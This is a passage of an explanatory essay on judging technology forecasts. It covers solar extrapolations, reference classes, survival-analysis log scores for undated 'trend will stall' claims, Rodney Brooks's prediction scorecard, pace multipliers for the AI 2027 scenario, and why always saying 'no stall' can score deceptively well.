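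In 2015 Farmer and Lafond compared the agency's scenario for high use of renewables with a simple extrapolation of the trend. The scenario had solar panels supplying 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050, while the extrapolation had solar supplying 20 percent of all energy, a much larger total, by 2027. Both now look badly wrong. Solar supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and at its recent pace will pass 16 percent before 2030, some two decades early. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar is nowhere near 20 percent of the total. Someone who noticed the agency's pessimism and trusted the extrapolation instead would have been far too optimistic.

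Birol replied about oil that the agency's scenarios are not forecasts. That is a fair defense of any one edition, but a weaker defense of a long series of editions that all erred in the same direction. If governments keep adopting stronger policies than they had announced, or panels keep turning out cheaper than the agency assumed, anyone who uses the scenarios for planning should adjust the solar figures upward.

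Successive editions share many assumptions, so this streak is stronger evidence against the agency's method than for continued growth in solar. The problem extends beyond one agency. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, says energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, blame unreliable forecasts partly on overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of past data so closely that it predicts the future badly.

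Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) used a newer method to try to forecast where growth will level off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, they fitted S-curves to the spread of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. In backtests, their forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5 percent of its final level. They conclude that even the agency's most aggressive scenarios are too pessimistic about solar.

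The forecast for solar in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 85,000, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Even this range may be too narrow. All 120 technologies used in the backtests grew to maturity, so the backtests can't show how often an early-stage technology fails to mature.

### Two reference classes for one trend

A forecaster who knows little about a technology's own history has to rely on a reference class, and the choice of class can change the answer substantially. For example, someone with no price records for solar modules might want to know whether they are likely to get steadily cheaper. Energy technologies are a reasonable class because modules produce electricity, but so is computer hardware, because modules are made from processed silicon in factories.

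Farmer and Lafond's 66 series include both kinds. The table leaves out solar modules themselves and turns each count into a probability using the rule of succession.

| Reference class | Number of series | Significant improvement | Probability for solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other energy technologies | 9 | 3 | 36% |
| Other energy technologies, without fuels | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 4 | 83% |

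The middle row removes crude oil, gasoline and Brazilian ethanol, which is reasonable because a solar module burns no fuel. Farmer and Lafond point out that fuel makes up about 40 percent of the cost of electricity from coal, and that its price shows no tendency to fall, which limits how cheap such electricity can get. But all three fuels had also failed to improve, so a forecaster who wanted a higher number would have removed them anyway. The hardware class has a different weakness, because it contains only four series and two of them, transistors and memory chips, come from the same industry.

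The choice of method matters less once a technology has a long record of its own. The random walk based on the 33 yearly changes in solar module prices available by 2013 gave a 25 percent chance of a slow decade. The plateaus that AI Impacts counted imply about a 33 percent chance of a stop within ten years, and Gott's formula gives 23 percent for a 33-year-old trend. These estimates are for slightly different events, but their range of 23 to 33 percent is far narrower than the earlier range of 36 to 83 percent. All three methods would still miss something like the floor under the cost of wind power, which Baumgärtner and Farmer found by separating the cost of the turbine from the other costs.

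## How to score a forecast that names no date

The estimates for solar modules all concerned the next ten years. Skeptics seldom set a deadline like that. When Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall," he gave no date by which readers could tell if he was wrong.

The forecast "This will hit a wall" comes true whenever the trend stalls, so growth so far can't refute it. Marking it false anyway makes the skeptics' streak of failures look longer than it is. Suppose 100 skeptics each make such a forecast about a different trend, and every trend has a constant hazard of stalling, with an expected wait of ten years. All 100 forecasts will eventually come true. But about 90 of the trends will still be growing after one year, and about 62 after 4.75 years. Marking those forecasts false gives a failure rate of 90 or 62 percent, depending only on when someone checks.

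Waiting for the stall and then marking the forecast true is no fairer. Anyone who had ever predicted the end of the trend would then be right, including a pundit who had predicted it every year for fifty years. The forecast remains open until the stall comes, but the time that has passed should count somewhat against it.

### Vague wording and the excuse of delay

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring the predictions of political experts. In a passage from *Superforecasting* that Econlib (2015) quotes, he and Dan Gardner explain why sensible people make forecasts without dates. The forecaster and the first readers share a rough idea of the timeline, so the forecast seems clear enough at the time, but years later nobody remembers what that timeline was.

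Words for probability also make a forecast hard to score. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility." Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, then asked each member of his team what the phrase meant. They had all agreed to use it, but their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent. No attack came, so the analyst who meant 80 percent was much further off than the one who meant 20.

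*How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) lists the probability ranges for other phrases. "It could happen" covered 2 to 56 percent, and "a real possibility" covered 22 to 89 percent. Only "slam dunk" or "sure thing" had a narrow range, from 95 to 100 percent.

A date doesn't help much if the measure is vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for old forecasts that could show how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was easy to check, and it was about 10 parts per million too high. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 was hard to check because it did not define "reliable."

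Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, sees considerable truth in the idea that pundits need to be vague to keep their followers' trust in a world full of surprises. Even the experts who answered precise questions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* often defended their forecasts after getting them wrong. One defense was that only the timing was off and the event would still happen.

Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds after a surprise, compared with the change Bayes' rule required, given the odds they had stated beforehand. He called experts who drew on many ideas foxes, and those who relied on one big idea hedgehogs. According to Collins's notes on Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved about 59 percent of the required amount and hedgehogs 19 percent. In some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

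Forecasters who say a stall is merely delayed are sometimes right, as the harbor engineer Ines would be if dredging had only postponed the stall she predicted. A fair scoring method has to allow some delay but limit how much.

### Scoring a forecast that is still open

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each survivor will die eventually, but not when. They call the missing date of death *right-censored*, meaning the event has not happened by the time of scoring but still could. Survival analysis deals with such data, and its methods work for trends too.

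The first step is to turn the skeptic's claim into a curve, S(t), which gives the probability that the trend has not stalled by time t. The curve starts at 1 and falls as time passes. A *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number measuring accuracy, then gives the claim a score:

- If the trend has not stalled by time t, the score is log S(t).
- If it stalled at time t, the score is log f(t), where f is the density, or the probability per year that the forecaster gave to a stall at about that time.

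Higher scores are better. As long as the trend keeps growing, a forecaster who was sure of this gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative score.

The simplest curve assumes a constant hazard. If the expected wait is w years, then S(t) is e^(−t/w) and f(t) is S(t)/w. The table applies this to a claim made in March 2022 and scored 4.75 years later, in December 2026, assuming the trend has not stalled on the chosen measure. The last column shows the score if the trend had instead stalled after one year.

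| Expected wait | S(4.75) | Score in December 2026 | Score if the trend had stalled in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.09 | −2.38 | −1.19 |
| 10 years | 0.62 | −0.48 | −2.40 |
| 30 years | 0.85 | −0.16 | −3.43 |

These scores mean little without a rival forecast of the same event to compare them with. A forecaster with no special knowledge could use the plateaus that AI Impacts counted, which suggest that any trend stalls at a rate of 3.9 percent a year. That rate implies a probability of 0.83 that growth would last until December 2026. If the skeptic meant two years, the evidence favors the rival forecast by a Bayes factor of 0.83/0.09, or about 9. If the skeptic meant ten years, the factor is only 1.3, and at 30 years the evidence very slightly favors the skeptic.

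The same sentence about the same trend could be a bad miss or no miss at all, depending on how long a wait the scorer assigns to it. A skeptic who meant two years took a risk and would have beaten the rival by a factor of about 8 if the trend had stalled in March 2023. An early stall would have earned almost no credit for a skeptic who meant 30 years, because that forecast risked almost nothing.

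The curve also shows how long a skeptic can plausibly say that the stall is only delayed. If the expected wait is two years, growth has less than a 5 percent chance of lasting past March 2028 under the skeptic's own theory. If the expected wait is ten years, the chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until 2052, and if it is 30 years, not until 2112.

The skeptic may also have been unsure that a stall would come. Suppose the claim meant an 80 percent chance of a stall, with an expected wait of two years, and a 20 percent chance of none. The probability of growth until December 2026 is then 0.27 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09), and the Bayes factor in the rival's favor falls from 9 to 3. An undated forecast usually states neither the confidence nor the expected wait, so the scorer has to supply both.

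### What the method can and cannot measure

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rule above is proper when the scoring date is fixed. For example, a skeptic who believes the wait will be ten years and expects the claim to be scored after 4.75 years has an expected score of −1.25 for reporting ten years. Claiming two years to attract attention would lower the expected score to −2.15, and claiming 30 years to play it safe would lower it to −1.41.

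*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this log score is proper and shows that several other popular scores for survival forecasts are not. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves the stronger result that, under an extension of the log score, only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives the log score from the general principle of cutting off the forecast at the same point as the data and scoring what is left. A scorer in December 2026 therefore ignores everything the skeptic predicted for later years. Two skeptics whose curves are identical until then get the same score, even if one expects a stall in 2027 and the other expects none before 2100.

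Their proof also assumes that observations stop for reasons unrelated to when the event will happen. This is reasonable if the scorer chose December 2026 in advance, but not if people stop recording a measure because it has stopped rising. AI researchers, for instance, tend to drop a test once the best models get nearly everything right. A scorer who treats the trend as unbroken up to the last published result could miss a stall that led people to stop publishing results.

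*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) adds that the usual scores can stop being proper when a study ends early or when some subjects will never have the event. In the paper's simulations, the log score still separated good models from bad ones, but the paper recommends using at least 50 to 100 cases and paying attention to how the models rank instead of to the scores themselves. Few skeptics have made 50 separate forecasts, and forecasts about the same trend overlap, so one person's score is at best a rough indication.

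### Assigning a wait and a measure

Because the result depends so heavily on the assigned wait, an optimist can always make a skeptic look foolish by choosing a short one, and a skeptic's friends can rescue the claim by choosing a long one. The following steps make that harder:

1. Ask the author, as soon as possible, for the chance of a stall within one, three, ten and 25 years. The answers are points on the curve. Tetlock and colleagues did something similar in *Long range subjective probability*, which scores judgments from 1988 and 1997 about the cumulative risk that countries' borders or nuclear status would change. Some of those questions could not be settled until 2022.
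2. If the author can't or won't answer, use the context. Jerome Pesenti's warning in 2019 that AI would hit a wall "at some point" sounds undated. But he gave a growth rate for costs and a level that nobody could afford, and together they imply a wait of about two years.
3. Choose the measure in the same way, from what the author wrote at the time, before looking at which measures have stalled.
4. Give the text to several judges without the author's name, and preferably to people who don't know what happened next.
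5. Report the score for the whole range of plausible waits.

A scorer should prefer anything the author wrote at the time to an explanation given years later, which is less reliable. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

In *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits* (2015), Tetlock describes trying a version of the other steps on newspaper columnists. Politically balanced panels of readers inferred the probability a columnist had meant, and the organizers published the estimates and invited the columnist to correct them. One panel took the economist Larry Summers's statement that "the risks tilt heavily toward inflation rates below official targets" to mean a probability of 70 to 99 percent, with a center of 85 percent. Superforecasters put the probability of the same outcome at 72 percent.

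The panel supplied a probability, but the quoted sentence also lacks a date. The date matters because inflation in the United States and the euro area was mostly below target for the rest of the 2010s and far above it in 2022. A panel that reads undated forecasts would also need to estimate how long a wait each one implies.

Tetlock's project used the middle of each range to keep things simple. That can hide large disagreements among the judges about how long a wait the forecaster meant. Suppose a third of the judges think a skeptic meant two years, a third think ten and a third think 30. The average wait is 14 years, which gives growth until December 2026 a probability of 0.71. Averaging the judges' three curves instead gives 0.52. Readers can't tell from either number that a third of the judges thought the forecast had badly failed.

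Hiding the author's name also has limits, since many judges would recognize a famous article from its first sentence. It should work better for obscure forecasts, and a fair sample would include many of them.

### Brooks's scorecard

Forecasters can avoid most of these difficulties by giving dates. On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He labeled each one "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime," which he defined as not before 2050. He promised to review the list every January until 2050, and he has left the original wording unchanged. Each time a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

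In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well after eight years but had been a little too optimistic overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was less than 8.5 percent.

In the middle of 2026, Brooks graded seven more of his predictions ahead of time, which left 19 open. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) explains the grade for one of the seven, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Brooks is very probably right, but his grade depends on a new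 forecast about how fast Waymo can grow.

A "no earlier than" forecast is also one-sided. Brooks will be right about a technology he dated "no earlier than 2036" if it arrives in 2036, in 2090 or never. Someone who gave every invention a distant date would have an excellent record but wouldn't help anyone decide what to build. A full probability curve is more demanding, because a forecaster who puts most of the probability in the distant future scores badly if the event comes soon after the stated date.

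Even when a forecast names a date, people can disagree about what would make it correct. Brooks predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. He counts this as correct because large language models won general acceptance in 2023. But language models are deep learning, so a stricter judge could say that he got only the date right.

In early 2025 Brooks introduced another category, "hemming and hawing," for technologies that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but differ from what their makers had promised. Waymo's taxis have no driver, but people in a control center can give the cars instructions when they get stuck. Brooks argues that this is not the self-driving car that everyone was predicting in 2018. He has a point, but some proponents of peak oil also defended their forecast by changing what counted after an apparent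 miss. For the prediction about 50 cities, Brooks did the opposite and counted remotely assisted taxis against himself. An outside judge applying one definition throughout would be more convincing than either choice.

### The pace of AI 2027

Another way to grade a forecast before its deadline is to measure how fast events are moving along the path it described. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid progress toward superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each quantity in the scenario a *pace multiplier*. If the scenario predicted that something would take 12 months and it takes 16, the multiplier is 0.75.

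In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. The parts varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- Its valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months. In the scenario this took about two, so the pace was roughly a third.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the best score was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5.

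The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine individual results. Averages over categories of predictions ranged from 58 to 66 percent. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this method a worse guide.

For one measure, even the predicted path was in doubt. METR's time horizon for coding, at 80 percent reliability, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the model behind the scenario. But the graph the project published with the scenario contained an error, and the time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph. A critic could reasonably insist on scoring against the published curve, since that was the one readers saw.

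A note added in July revised the overall pace to about 75 percent. In August the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and averaging method. Part of the change may have come from the graders dropping the test scores predicted for mid-2025, including the disappointing result on SWE-bench Verified. Their largest error was on public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of it. To their credit, they kept that measure in the grading and reported their doubts.

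Expressing a delay as a multiplier requires the scenario's authors to say how late it is, rather than excuse it as merely late, and lets readers apply the same factor to the rest of it. At 65 percent of the original speed, the final jump from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

An average pace is a poor way to detect a stall. If progress matched a scenario for two years and then stopped for a year, its average pace would be 0.67 times the scenario's, the same as if it had moved at two-thirds of the scenario's speed for all three years. To tell these cases apart, graders need to calculate the pace for the latest year separately. The method also requires a predicted path to compare progress with, and skeptics who say only that progress will stall have not given one.

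### The forecaster who always says "no stall"

People who never predict a change can also score better than they deserve. Suppose a trend has a 5 percent chance of stalling each year. One forecaster always puts the chance at zero, and another, who is calibrated, always puts it at 5 percent. A common way to compare them is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the trend stalls and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score is better, unlike a log score, where higher is better.

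| | Year without a stall | Year with a stall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, always "no stall" | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Brier score, calibrated | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| Log score, always "no stall" | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Log score, calibrated | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.20 |

The calibrated forecaster has the better expected Brier score, but only by 0.0025. The forecaster who always says "no stall" is ahead on both scores until the trend stalls, and has a 60 percent chance of still being ahead after ten years. When the stall comes, that forecaster loses as many Brier points as 39 quiet years would have gained. The log penalty is infinite, because the forecaster gave zero probability to something that happened. A forecast of 0.1 percent would avoid the infinite penalty, but its expected log score would still be −0.35, well below the calibrated forecaster's −0.20.

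In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, Scott Alexander describes people who succeed by following rules like this. A security guard ignores every noise because it is always the wind. A futurist denies that any invention will change anything, and Alexander supposes that he gets the best scores of all. Alexander writes that each of these people could be replaced by a rock with their usual answer carved on it.

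The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Rock is Strong* that Alexander's futurist would not have the best scores, because a forecaster who gives every change a probability near zero will lose all his points the first time one happens. Mowshowitz adds that "nothing ever changes" is hard to turn into clear questions, since plenty of countries have become dictatorships and people now trade large amounts of cryptocurrency. He is right about a long record with well-chosen questions. But the futurist can still have the best score in a record too short to include a big change, and most forecasting records are short.

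Alexander worries mainly about the people who rely on such experts. In one of his stories, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes warn her that the lava looks strange. A rival group always says the volcano is not erupting, and because this is nearly always true, the queen and her successors promote them. Centuries later, all the advisers belong to that group, and nobody warns the last queen before the eruption. For an event this rare, the expected Brier scores of "never" and the correct probability differ by only one millionth, so scoring the advisers could hardly have helped her.

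The advisers also make each other seem more reliable than they are. Someone who starts out 99.9 percent sure that nothing will happen may become even surer after several advisers agree. If the advisers all follow the same rule, their agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of analysts who all expect a trend to continue because earlier skeptics were wrong.

An expert who can read the warning signs forecasts better than either forecaster in the table, but a tally of failed predictions can make that expert look worse. Suppose the signs appear in one year out of five, and the trend has a 25 percent chance of stalling in those years and no chance in other years. The overall hazard is still 5 percent. An expert who gives these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.0375, better than the calibrated forecaster's 0.0475. Yet on average, three out of four of the expert's warnings will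 be followed by another year of growth, and anyone collecting failed predictions could quote all of those.
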